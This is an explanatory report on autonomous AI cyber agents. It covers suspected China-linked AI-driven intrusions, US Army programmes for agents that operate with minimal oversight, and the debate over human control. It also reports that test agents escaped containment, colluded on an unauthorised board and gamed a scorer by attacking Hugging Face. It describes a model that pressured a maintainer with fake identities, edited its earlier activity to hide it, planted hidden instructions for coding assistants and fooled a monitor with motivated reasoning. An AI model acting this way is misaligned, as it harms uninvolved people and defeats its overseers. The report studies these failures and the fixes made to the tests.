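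This disagreement also affects whether the attack counts as the first of its kind. Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, believes it is the first disclosed case of a *fully* automated attack on a government. Anthropic had already claimed the first documented attack carried out *largely* without human intervention, and that campaign also reached government agencies. The two claims differ in how much people did, which is the least certain part of both accounts.

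It is also unclear how much harm the attack did. In AsiaOne's *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (2026), the ministry says the affected bodies successfully "handled" it. Even if they did, they could not recover personnel records that the attackers had already copied.

### The reported breach of US agencies

The latest case became public on 4 December 2026. Hackers tied to China are suspected of breaching several US agencies, including sensitive networks used by the CIA and FBI, according to AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026). Bosch (2026) also names the Department of Agriculture among the agencies in *China-Linked Hackers Suspected in AI-Assisted Breaches of Federal Agencies*. The attackers reportedly used an AI tool called Artex, which can automate attacks and move quickly from one organisation to the next.

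The New York Times based its story on accounts from US officials. The White House and the FBI did not immediately comment, and the US cybersecurity agency CISA declined to comment. The reports show that officials suspect a Chinese link and the use of an automated tool, but not which decisions Artex made and which its users made.

### How firm are the attributions?

| Intrusion | Suspected attacker | Who says so | Basis |
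|---|---|---|---|
| About 30 organisations, 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group | Anthropic | None given in its report |
| Mexican government, 2025–26 | Hacker group SHADOW-AETHER-040 | Trend Micro | Leaked conversations and matching technical indicators |
| Thailand, Afghanistan and others, 2026 | Chinese actors | Hunt.io | Servers in Hong Kong holding logs and stolen code |
| Taiwanese government, July 2026 | Someone linked to China | Outside experts | Simplified Chinese in the attackers' files |
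| US agencies, reported December 2026 | Hackers tied to China | US officials | Statements to the New York Times |

Only Anthropic directly calls the attackers in its case state-sponsored. In the Taiwan case, the ministry said the attack came from overseas, but neither Dream nor the government confirmed a more specific origin. Experts suspect China mainly because of the language in the files. Security Affairs' *China-Linked Hackers Use AI Agents in Autonomous Attack on Taiwan* explains that the attackers' internal messages used Simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, while the stolen data used the Traditional Chinese of Taiwan's government.

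The use of Simplified Chinese is a reasonable but weak clue. People in Singapore also write it, and an attacker who wanted to implicate China could easily use it. It also doesn't show whether the attacker was a government unit, a contractor or a criminal, and the experts left open whether the instigator was public or private. A server in Hong Kong is even weaker evidence, because foreigners can rent one.

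China routinely denies such accusations. Given several independent cases, at least some hackers working for the Chinese state probably use AI agents. But the public evidence does not identify an agency or military unit, or show whether these campaigns belong to an official programme.

### ECHOTRIBBLE

The US Army's plans are easier to trace because it needs contractors to build the software. *The Army Wants to Sic AI Agents on Its Enemies* (Biddle, 2026) revealed details of a programme called ECHOTRIBBLE, based on documents that the news site The Intercept obtained. Army Cyber Command (ARCYBER), which runs the Army's defensive and offensive operations on computer networks, wants agents that can "autonomously navigate infrastructures" and are capable of "identifying and neutralizing identified threats/targets".

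The programme was partly public. ARCYBER's technology centre runs it with the Cyber Fusion Innovation Center (CFIC), a defence non-profit that publishes information for interested companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *US Army picks a bid for ECHOTRIBBLE*, found a public requirement that the tool "must operate with minimal human oversight". In an example from the public slides, the software starts on one laptop, searches the local network and produces copies for three more devices, two made by Apple and one running Windows.

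A leaked question-and-answer document for contractors says ECHOTRIBBLE is mainly for offensive missions. Tom's Hardware's *US Army reportedly developing program that would deploy AI agents* compares the planned agents to computer worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. The agents would move quietly, report little to their operators and delete themselves when finished.

According to the same document, which Stanciuc quotes, "neutralizing" might mean disabling a threat permanently or temporarily, or "deleting the threat from the target". An operator can reverse a temporary shutdown but may be unable to restore what an agent has deleted. The wording also leaves unclear whether the action is attack or defence, since deleting a threat from a target could mean removing hostile software from one of the Army's own machines.

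It is equally unclear who would choose the target. "Identified" targets might be machines that a person listed in advance and the agent only has to find. But the agent is also supposed to do some "identifying" itself. If it only has to recognise a listed machine, it could still confuse two machines with the same name, as in the earlier billing server example. If it has to decide which machines count as threats, its judgement matters much more, and so does who has legal authority for the attack.

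Some of the requirements make supervision difficult. The agents should be able to work in air-gapped systems, which have no connection to outside networks. If an operator cannot reach an agent, they cannot approve its next step or order it to stop. The agent would also need to carry its decision model, or at least enough instructions to act alone, because it could not consult a large language model in a distant data centre. Self-deletion would remove the agent after a successful mission, but might not remove one that never found its target and kept searching.

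The Army has not explained how it would handle these problems. Bot Mutiny's *Army Cyber Command Plans ECHOTRIBBLE Autonomous AI Agents to "Neutralize" Targets* (2026) reports that ARCYBER did not respond to The Intercept's questions, including one about how it would prevent accidental damage. The command may have answers it doesn't want opponents to read, but outsiders cannot assume that it does.

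ECHOTRIBBLE is at an early stage. Companies submitted 65 proposals, and five companies presented theirs at an online event in early October 2026. The organisers picked one company on 8 October but did not publicly name it, and a contract was still to follow. *Documents Reveal Military Plan for Agentic AI That Hacks U.S. Adversaries* (Pearl, 2026) found no clear sign that the Army had obtained a working tool.

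The slides give about 23 November as the planned date for a prototype, roughly six months after the start of work. That date looks unrealistic for a company chosen in October. If development takes the full six months, the prototype would arrive in April 2027 at the earliest. The company could deliver sooner if it adapts a product it already has.

### Task Force Lexington

ARCYBER is also building agents itself. It set up a team, Task Force Lexington, in April 2026, and ARCYBER's commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, revealed it in August. In DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’*, Eubank says the team of about eight to ten people had created and trained agents in around 45 days. Each agent takes on a human job, such as data engineer or exploitation analyst.

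Some agents have taken on red team roles, which appear to be authorised testing. ARCYBER also had 17 "agentic mission elements and cyber protection mission elements" hunting for intruders on the Pentagon's own network every day. Neither activity shows that the agents have attacked an opponent.

The searches go further than anything CSET found in operational use around 2023. But they may not meet CSET's definition of autonomous cyber defence, because Eubank said that people give these agents their missions and oversee them.

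Eubank also said in August that ARCYBER had not "turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf". In military usage, to assume a risk is to decide that a possible harm is acceptable. For example, if an agent found a suspicious program on a server that soldiers were using, disconnecting the server might stop an intruder but might also interrupt an operation. Under Eubank's policy, a person would have to decide whether to disconnect it.

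*ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026) describes how ARCYBER plans to loosen its limits on agents over time. Agents first work in a sandbox, a closed test environment. People check and retrain them, then gradually allow them onto the Army's network and remove some of the restrictions. By October, the team had planned a defensive unit made up entirely of agents. AI companies had recently admitted that agents had attacked outsiders during tests, but Eubank said that none of ARCYBER's agents had "strayed". That claim is hard to judge without knowing how many missions the agents had completed or what would count as straying.

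In October, Eubank said that all of this work still had a human in the loop, but that does not necessarily mean a person approved each action. *US Army Cyber Command charts course for human-AI equilibrium* (Ceder, 2026) reports that each team of agents checked in with its human team daily, and that a governance board decided which tasks agents could do unsupervised. GPT-6.2 Astra typically took over AISI's hardened range in about 15 hours, so a similarly capable agent could complete an entire intrusion between two daily check-ins.

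The Army's agents may be much less capable than that. In August, Eubank said ARCYBER had purposely avoided commercial frontier models, partly because of the cost of tokens. AISI's results therefore provide little evidence of how well the Army's agents perform, and the Army has not published comparable tests. Eubank said an agent could do in two days what had taken an analytics support officer six months. That would be about 90 times as fast, but the comparison leaves out the quality of the work and the time people spent checking it.

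### The Army's 2025 roadmap

These projects have moved faster than the Army once planned. *Forging the Future* (Roman, 2025) describes an ARCYBER roadmap that begins with AI assisting people and reaches "semi-autonomous digital agents by 2033". Its tool for red teams, GHOSTCREW, predicts attack paths and recommends actions to human operators. On Mayoral-Vilches's scale, GHOSTCREW is closer to level 2, where a person still carries out the attack, than to an autonomous agent.

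A year later, agents were searching the Pentagon's network, and ARCYBER was asking companies for an attacker that needed minimal oversight. The command's ambitions had changed quickly, but this does not mean that the Army met its 2033 goal seven years early. The roadmap described what ARCYBER expected to achieve across its operations, whereas the newer projects involve a small team and a product that may not yet exist.

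A separate effort, Project Griffin, is meant to produce agents that take defensive actions automatically. In *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs*, Lawrence (2026) reports an Army official's concern that opponents could exploit weaknesses in the agents themselves. More than 100 companies or teams submitted proposals, and the Army had narrowed these to two by mid-October.

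### From research to offensive use

Reports about military AI often treat a research project, a test and an attack as if they were the same. Publicly known programmes have reached different stages:

| Programme | Research and development | Authorised testing | Defensive use | Offensive use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECHOTRIBBLE | One bid chosen | None reported | Not the main purpose | Planned |
| Task Force Lexington | Building and training agents | Sandbox and red team roles | Searching the Pentagon's network, with human oversight | None confirmed |
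| GHOSTCREW | Tool developed | Advises human red teams | Not its purpose | None reported |
| Project Griffin | Two proposals remaining | None reported | Planned | Not its purpose |
| UK defence research programme | Learned defenders | Trials on realistic equipment | None confirmed | Not its purpose |

Offensive use is the most uncertain. Ceder reports that Eubank said ARCYBER already uses AI to attack networks as well as defend them. The AI could be an agent that chooses its own steps, or only software that helps analysts sort data before soldiers carry out an attack. The Army has not specified which.

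Even less is public about other countries. The UK programme in the table is the Ministry of Defence research described earlier. The NATO example is the proposal for automated blue teams in the Locked Shields exercise. Both concern defence and don't show what British or other NATO forces might be developing for attacks.

The main public evidence for China is the series of intrusions that companies and officials have linked to it, though none has been publicly traced to a particular military unit. For Israel, the only hint is indirect. Amir Becker, an executive at Dream who spent years running cyber operations for the Israeli military intelligence unit 8200, told the Financial Times that the attack on Taiwan was more autonomous than anything Becker had previously seen directed at a government. This might suggest that Unit 8200 had nothing similar when Becker worked there, but a former officer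 would be unlikely to reveal a secret programme, and Becker now works for a company that benefits from concern about such attacks.

Governments usually keep offensive cyber programmes secret, so a lack of public information about one is weak evidence that it does not exist. ECHOTRIBBLE had a public web page and an event with 43 attendees from 29 organisations, yet its offensive focus became widely known only when someone leaked the document written for contractors.

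## Why have agents under test acted against real outsiders?

During tests in 2026, AI agents working on hacking tasks broke into real companies and tried to deceive people who had no part in the tests. In some cases the testers had failed to contain the agents, and in others they had given them internet access, either on purpose or by mistake. But some models used these openings far more readily than others, so test design can only be part of the explanation.

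### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark with an automated scorer. It had reduced the models' safeguards and meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, the agents got past these controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure, as well as the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the agents also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name.

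Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents that first looked for ways to cheat were usually ones OpenAI had accidentally given impossible tasks.

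The agents attacked Hugging Face largely to find out how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the board, they could already produce the flag for any of their tasks, but they expected the scorer to read the record of each attempt and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. The scorer did not make the check they were trying to defeat.

Many agents acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they expected it to help the group. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for others, so a drive to raise their own scores does not fully explain their behavior.

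OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside investigation focused on 7 to 13 July and excluded earlier incidents during training, so it is good evidence of what the agents did that week but not of how the models came to behave this way.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

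UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. The agents had internet access from the start because AISI wanted them to be able to download tools, as a human attacker would. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 out-of-scope actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

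In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. It created several fake identities and used them to pressure the maintainer into accepting the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also sent harmful files to real people and planted hidden instructions for AI coding assistants.

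GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were less serious. OpenAI (2026) reports that the model used an access credential that another company's agent had left in public. It also exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, but the setup did not work and there is no evidence that any real system contacted it.

### Irregular and Anthropic's disclosures

Testers at the security firm Irregular meant to keep the agents offline and told them they had no internet access, but a configuration error left the connection open. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website. An OpenAI model broke into the real site and operated it with login details it had found.

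Anthropic began reviewing its own tests after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three incidents at Irregular, and the company later found a fourth in tests built by the same firm:

| Claude model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company with the same name as its fictional target, in four runs | Recognised that the company was real but continued |
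| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in a public software registry | Argued that it was still in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the company was real |
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after being unable to abort its task | Not yet investigated in depth |

Fifteen real systems ran the package that Mythos 5 published. One belonged to a security company, and the agent used credentials from that system to get into the company's database.

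Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that a testing error gave a Meta model internet access, and the model then exploited a weakness at another company. A Google model gained unauthorised access to three outside systems.

### How often did each model go out of scope?

Mythos 5 went out of scope in 9 of its 43 runs at AISI, or 21 percent, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of 35, or 3 percent, and the other five models never did in 44 runs. If the runs were independent, a difference this large between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time.

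But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used these. Even GPT-5.6 Sol's only out-of-scope run relied partly on a credential from another agent.

Mythos 5 agents went out of scope in 9 of 43 runs, or 21 percent. That rate probably overstates how often a fresh agent would start such an attack, because AISI says that the actions came primarily from a single agent's sustained activity. If one agent went out of scope on its own and the other eight only followed its trail, the model started an attack in 1 of 43 runs, or about 2 percent, which is no more often than GPT-5.6 Sol.

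Simulations avoid this problem because no run can leave anything behind for the next. AISI's researchers gave eight models 100 invented hacking challenges, each with a stated target and a history of failed attempts. A language model produced all the responses from the simulated network, so nothing the agents did could reach a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, report how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider:

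| Developer | Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

This is much better evidence that Mythos 5 is unusually prone to such attacks than the original incident was. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because most of its runs filled the model's context and ended early.

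Anthropic's first review found six harmful runs among 141,006. This rate does not measure how often an agent attacks outsiders when it is stuck and has internet access, because the total includes runs in which the agent may have had no working connection or no reason to look beyond its assigned target.

### Impossible tasks and rewards for cheating

The most common factor in these cases is that the agent got stuck. The Hugging Face attack arose from impossible tasks. At Irregular, Opus 4.7 and the internal research model looked elsewhere after they had trouble reaching their fictional targets. Some of AISI's prompts contained errors that made the challenge appear to have no permitted solution. But AISI also saw out-of-scope actions in runs where the agent had the instructions it needed, so impossible tasks don't explain every case.

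Training may explain why agents go so far to complete a task. In reinforcement learning, a badly designed task may reward a model for cheating. To test the effect, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating was possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the resulting model broke out of a simulated test environment and attacked simulated outsiders. The same model did not behave as badly before this training, and neither did several of Anthropic's public models.

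The experiment shows that rewarding cheating can lead to this behaviour, but it does not prove that such rewards caused the real incidents. Anthropic had selected the 80 environments for their flaws. A review in spring 2026 flagged just over 10 percent of the environments in its normal training, for problems that included broken tasks as well as opportunities to cheat. A later analysis found no single root cause in the company's training. METR wants outside researchers to investigate links between training and the behaviour, including whether particular training runs reinforced it, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

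### Disabled safeguards and unclear scope

The testers had disabled safeguards that might have stopped the attacks. Anthropic found that the filters on its public model Claude Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. The lack of safeguards helps explain why the attacks got so far, but not why the models attempted them, because a filter blocks an attack without changing the model's tendency to attempt it.

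Testers also set incomplete limits on what agents could do. In its prompt, AISI listed the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but gave no rules for using the internet. Anthropic did not specify in its prompts which systems were in scope. It said only that the agent had no internet access, which was false. An agent that believed this could conclude that any website it reached was part of the exercise.

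Clearer limits would probably have helped with Opus 4.7, which recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the attack was allowed. When Anthropic replayed parts of the incident with added clues that the attack was unauthorised, the model went ahead much less often.

### Did the agents think their targets were fictional?

Anthropic at first thought its incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures. The models had been told they were in a simulation, so treating real systems as simulated was "arguably" reasonable. In September, the company withdrew this assessment, saying it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed.

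AISI tested this explanation for the attack on the open-source maintainer. Järviniemi and colleagues took a summary of Mythos 5's work from just before it submitted the malicious code. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the agent was on the real internet, then let the model continue in a simulation for up to 50 steps. Separately, they asked the model whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm anyone.

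After about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

The researchers emphasise those three runs, which are worrying because they show that an explicit prohibition did not always work. But the other 22 are just as important. The prohibition changed the model's behaviour far more than the information about who would be harmed did. This suggests that clear instructions can prevent many attacks, but that testers cannot rely on the model to work out the limits from the facts.

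Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for treating the maintainer as fictional. In 90 percent of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers have such files. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as evidence of a simulation, even though it really was 2026. All 15 kinds of invalid argument that the researchers listed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning" because they would expect random mistakes to support both conclusions.

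Anthropic found a similar pattern in its own Mythos 5 incident. When it showed separate copies of the model individual results from the attack without the preceding context, they were much more likely to interpret the results as signs of a real system than the model had been during the attack. Stronger evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge that it might cause harm, but the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

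These experiments are limited because the replayed attacks were in fact simulated, so models that described them that way were correct. A model's written reasoning may also leave out some of what influenced its choices. Still, a sincere mistake about the target is unlikely to be the main cause. Mythos 5 continued after researchers corrected the mistake, Opus 4.7 had identified its target as real, and many agents in the Hugging Face attack acknowledged that it was out of scope.

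The problem is not limited to Mythos 5. Six of the seven models in AISI's main replay comparison often continued the attack under the same conditions in which they answered, when asked, that it would harm real people. But the result depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

### What limited the harm

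In AISI's test, people and ordinary security practices stopped the worst attempts. The maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected some code was malicious opened it in an isolated environment. AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the out-of-scope activity began, and staff stopped the tests within about an hour. AISI found no real-world harm but warned that several attempts had come close to succeeding.

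The incidents at Irregular affected outsiders. Opus 4.7 got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data, and Anthropic later reported that the model also deleted records. The public registry's security systems removed Mythos 5's package after about an hour. Anthropic had reached two of the three organisations in its first report by the time it was published, and neither had noticed the intrusions. The fourth incident took place in January, but Anthropic did not find it until August.

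Testers also cannot rely on an agent to stop itself. The internal research model ended its attack after recognising that its target was real, which Anthropic initially treated as encouraging. But when the company reran the incident from different points, the model usually continued the attack. In AISI's replays, models that stopped attacking the maintainer typically did not undo their earlier actions.

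### How the organisations changed their tests

AISI now requires testers to justify giving agents internet access, which used to be standard in its cyber ranges. It is adding monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen, and extra checks that each task has a permitted solution. It has also searched about 40,000 records of past tests for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

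Anthropic temporarily paused its cyber tests and built a system that checks for attempts to escape a test environment. The system blocks such an action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also asks outside testers to isolate agents from the internet by default, state the scope in every prompt, confirm that tasks are solvable and monitor each run.

One of its recommendations is to write limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of claims, such as "You do not have internet access". If someone misconfigures the network, the instruction still applies, but the claim becomes false and the agent may then treat whatever it finds as part of the simulation.

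OpenAI paused some training for two weeks. It also stopped research in which models could run code or use tools that reached the internet, and reviewed this work case by case before allowing it to resume. In August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, according to Virtualization Review's *OpenAI slows frontier AI training after Hugging Face breach, adds new safeguards* (2026). Irregular paused the affected tests and added safeguards to the test environment.

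These measures would probably have prevented most of the incidents. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. But a monitor that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's argument that it was in a simulation also convinced the monitor.

### Faulty tests or a faulty disposition?

Some experts mainly blame the people who designed the tests. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American. She thinks describing the agents as "going rogue" hides the human decisions that made the attacks possible. The programmer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that AISI's agents attacked real targets when they had internet access and no filters. Ciaran Martin, who founded the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, points out that the tests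 failed in different ways but all lacked adequate monitoring.

Marius Hobbhahn, who leads the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, is more worried about the models. Several companies have seen similar behaviour despite having strong financial reasons to prevent it, which suggests to him that it is hard to remove. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) also reports that researchers think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

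The experiments suggest that test design and the models' dispositions both contributed to the attacks. In AISI's simulations, models facing the same challenges attacked outsiders in anywhere from 0 to 60 percent of runs, a difference that test design alone should not produce. Yet behavior also depended on the setup, since a line in the instructions cut Mythos 5's attacks from 25 in 25 runs to 3.

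Better tests could still miss an agent's willingness to attack outsiders. An agent in a sealed network with a solvable task has no opportunity and little reason to attack an outsider, so its good behavior there is weak evidence of what it would do when stuck on a live network. Testers therefore also need simulations that tempt an agent to break the rules.

Newer Claude models do better in such simulations, but it is unclear how much their underlying behaviour has improved. Anthropic partly attributes the better results to changes in training. Järviniemi and colleagues caution that the newer models are also much better at recognising when their conduct is being tested, and may behave well for that reason. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was being tested in only 2 percent of its runs. The results also depend heavily on the scenario. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 attacked in at most 1 percent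 of AISI's runs, but took severely harmful actions in roughly 30 percent of Anthropic's, where the only solution was out of scope.

GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders more often than earlier OpenAI models, but in 89 percent of its runs it also said, correctly, that the results it was receiving were fabricated. It might be more careful with real people, or it might conclude that they are fabricated too, as Mythos 5 did.

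## Can people keep control of an agent that acts faster than they do?

The main argument for letting military agents act without approval is speed. As Garrett (2026), in *Speed as a Weapon*, puts it in an article for Army Cyber Command, "the primary weapon is speed". The argument runs as follows:

1. Attacks now move faster than people can respond.
2. An agent that waits for a person to approve each step loses its speed.
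3. Agents must therefore act alone.

The first two claims are partly true, but the conclusion does not follow from them, especially when the agent is the attacker.

### Are attacks too fast for people?

The security company CrowdStrike (2026) tracks breakout time, the time an intruder takes to get from the first compromised machine to another. Criminal groups took 29 minutes on average in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, found that the criminals who first break into a network increasingly work directly with a second group, sometimes handing over access in less than 30 seconds. A minor alert can therefore quickly become a serious intrusion.

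But a hand-over only transfers access, and the second group still has to do the damage. Many attackers are also in no hurry. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) distinguishes criminals who want an immediate effect from spies who want to stay hidden. The median time that intruders went undetected rose from 11 days to 14. A defender who takes two weeks to notice an intruder gains little by responding in one second instead of ten minutes.

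The claim is therefore strongest for a fast attack that the defender has already detected. Even a very capable agent can be slow enough for people to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra typically needed about 15 hours to take over AISI's hardened range.

### How much time does approval cost?

Suppose an agent needs 200 actions to complete an operation, and each takes ten seconds. Without human review, the operation takes about 33 minutes. If a person spends two minutes reviewing each action, it takes more than seven hours. If the person reviews only the five most important actions, it takes about 43 minutes.

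Approving every step forfeits most of the agent's speed, but approving only a few barely slows it. The attackers in the espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed worked this way, making a few decisions in minutes while the agent worked for hours. Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), of the Army Cyber Institute at West Point, describe the same trade-off in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*. They warn that errors build up unnoticed if people check too rarely, and they consider the right frequency an open problem.

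Much of the delay in military cyber operations also occurs before hands-on work begins. In *Cyber Operations Aren't Slow*, Neslony (2026), who spent more than 20 years in the field, recalls US special forces needing help finding a hostage within 30 minutes. Neslony says that US Cyber Command often takes weeks or months to contribute to a crisis, partly because distant senior officials must approve the work and too few people can adapt tools to an unfamiliar target. Only dozens of the roughly 6,200 people in Cyber Command's operational force have that skill.

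An agent could ease the skills shortage, but it would not remove the wait for permission if the same officials still had to authorise the operation.

Neslony also discusses the security researcher Lennart Maschmeyer's argument that a cyber operation can have any two of speed, control and intensity, but not all three. A rushed operation, for example, may hit the wrong system. Neslony thinks better organisation could overcome this, because the best operators already achieve all three. This is one practitioner's judgement, and the article gives no data to support it.

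Neslony still proposes that people make the critical decisions, with agents freeing their time by handling time-consuming work such as reconnaissance and choosing tools. Commanders would set rules in advance and let a trained person near the action apply them, as they already do with the specialists who call in airstrikes.

### The Army's 2026 wargame

The US Army explored the speed argument on 27 April 2026 in a half-day wargame at the Pentagon with executives from 14 technology companies. In the scenario, a crisis in the Indo-Pacific had become a cyber war by 2027. An opponent was using AI to attack Army networks continuously and adapt to their defences, too quickly for human defenders to keep up.

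According to Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry*, the wargame was more like a seminar than a simulation. Each executive suggested how to respond, and officers and officials asked questions, but the exercise produced no definitive answers.

The wargame is not evidence that agents need to act alone, because the scenario assumed that the attacks were too fast for people, and nobody measured whether independent agents would have defended the networks better than supervised ones. Some participants also had a commercial interest in the answer. Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses* lists among the companies CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and OpenAI, which sell security tools or the AI models behind them.

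The officials were left mainly with a policy question about how much risk to accept. Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army Secretary, said that in a conflict "perhaps there's a different risk appetite than in normal peacetime". Lieutenant General Eubank said that Army Cyber Command needed to work out a "risk acceptance continuum". In August, Eubank was still saying that people were responsible for all risk.

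Tolerance for risk might reasonably change in war, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose an agent sees suspicious activity on a server, and there is a 10 percent chance that it is a real attack. Disconnecting the server needlessly does 1 unit of harm, so the expected harm from a false alarm is 0.9 units. If a real attack would do 5 units of harm in peacetime, disconnecting prevents an expected 0.5 units, and the agent should wait for a person. If the same attack would do 50 units of harm in war, disconnecting prevents an expected 5 units, and the agent should act without waiting.

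The Army has since turned some of the ideas into projects. AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* reports that Pugh's office identified about 20 possible capabilities and narrowed them to three areas. One is Project Griffin, whose agents would respond to intruders alongside a human operator, or perhaps eventually without one. Pugh acknowledged that this raises policy and legal questions.

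### Does the case for defence also apply to attack?

Officials told Axios that the wargame was about defending the Army's networks, not using AI offensively. The case for autonomy is weaker for attackers than for defenders, who may have to respond at three in the morning. An attacker usually chooses when to begin, and can spend weeks studying the target and wait until the right people are available to approve the operation.

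Some attacks are urgent, as Neslony's hostage case shows. A military might also want to disable a machine that is attacking it. Still, a person can often approve the objective beforehand and let the agent choose the steps. If defenders discover the agent partway through, it may have only seconds to react, but it can stop without approval. The attacker might then lose its access, though that is usually less serious than an unauthorised attack.

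Mistakes in attack and defence also harm different people. If a defensive agent wrongly disconnects an Army server, the Army suffers and can usually reconnect it, but an offensive agent's mistake may harm a hospital or a neutral country. In war, the harm may be greater because a mistaken attack could bring another country into the conflict. Weighing the risks may therefore favour caution in attack, even though it favours quick action in defence.

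Agents on isolated networks, where ECHOTRIBBLE is meant to work, are autonomous because they have no connection to their operators, regardless of how fast the attack is.

### What could go wrong?

An autonomous agent could attack the wrong system because it mistakes one machine for another or misunderstands its limits, as in some of the 2026 test incidents. An opponent could also cause such a mistake on purpose. Participants in the Army's wargame discussed how to lure and manipulate enemy agents, and the same methods might steer an American agent towards an innocent third party. The Atlantic Council (2022) warned that accidents may also become more likely as attackers develop and deploy tools faster.

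An attack can also spread far beyond its target, as NotPetya did without any AI. In June 2017, attackers whom the US and British governments later identified as the Russian military hid this malware in an update to a popular Ukrainian accounting program. It copied itself between machines, made their data unrecoverable, and spread worldwide through multinational companies with offices in Ukraine. It even hit Russia's state oil company, Rosneft. The shipping company Maersk lost up to $300 million and the drug maker Merck about $870 million. The White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion.

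An AI agent might do less damage than NotPetya, because it could check who owned a machine before attacking it. But an agent that can write its own attacks might also do more. NotPetya had only a few built-in ways to spread, and a network that blocked all of them was safe from it, whereas such an agent could look for another way in.

A third danger is that an agent could provoke a conflict through an act nobody ordered. Suppose its task is to copy files from a military supplier, and on the way it takes over a server that also carries missile warnings. The server's owner cannot tell whether the agent is passing through or preparing to disable the warning system. The government that sent the agent might not know what it had done, and even if that government truthfully denied planning to disable the system, the denial would be hard to believe.

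Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that autonomous cyber weapons create a credible path to catastrophe, and that AI safety advocates and military ethicists have paid too little attention to the risk of losing control of these weapons. Cyberattacks have rarely led to armed conflict so far, but people directed those attacks and could choose to hold back, so the record may not apply to agents that act alone.

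Finally, an operator may be unable to call an agent back. If two governments agreed on a ceasefire while an agent was inside an isolated network, it could continue attacking because it would never receive the order to stop. Recall is harder if the agent has copied itself. If there are 40 copies and each independently has a 99 percent chance of receiving the order, the chance that all 40 receive it is 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67 percent.

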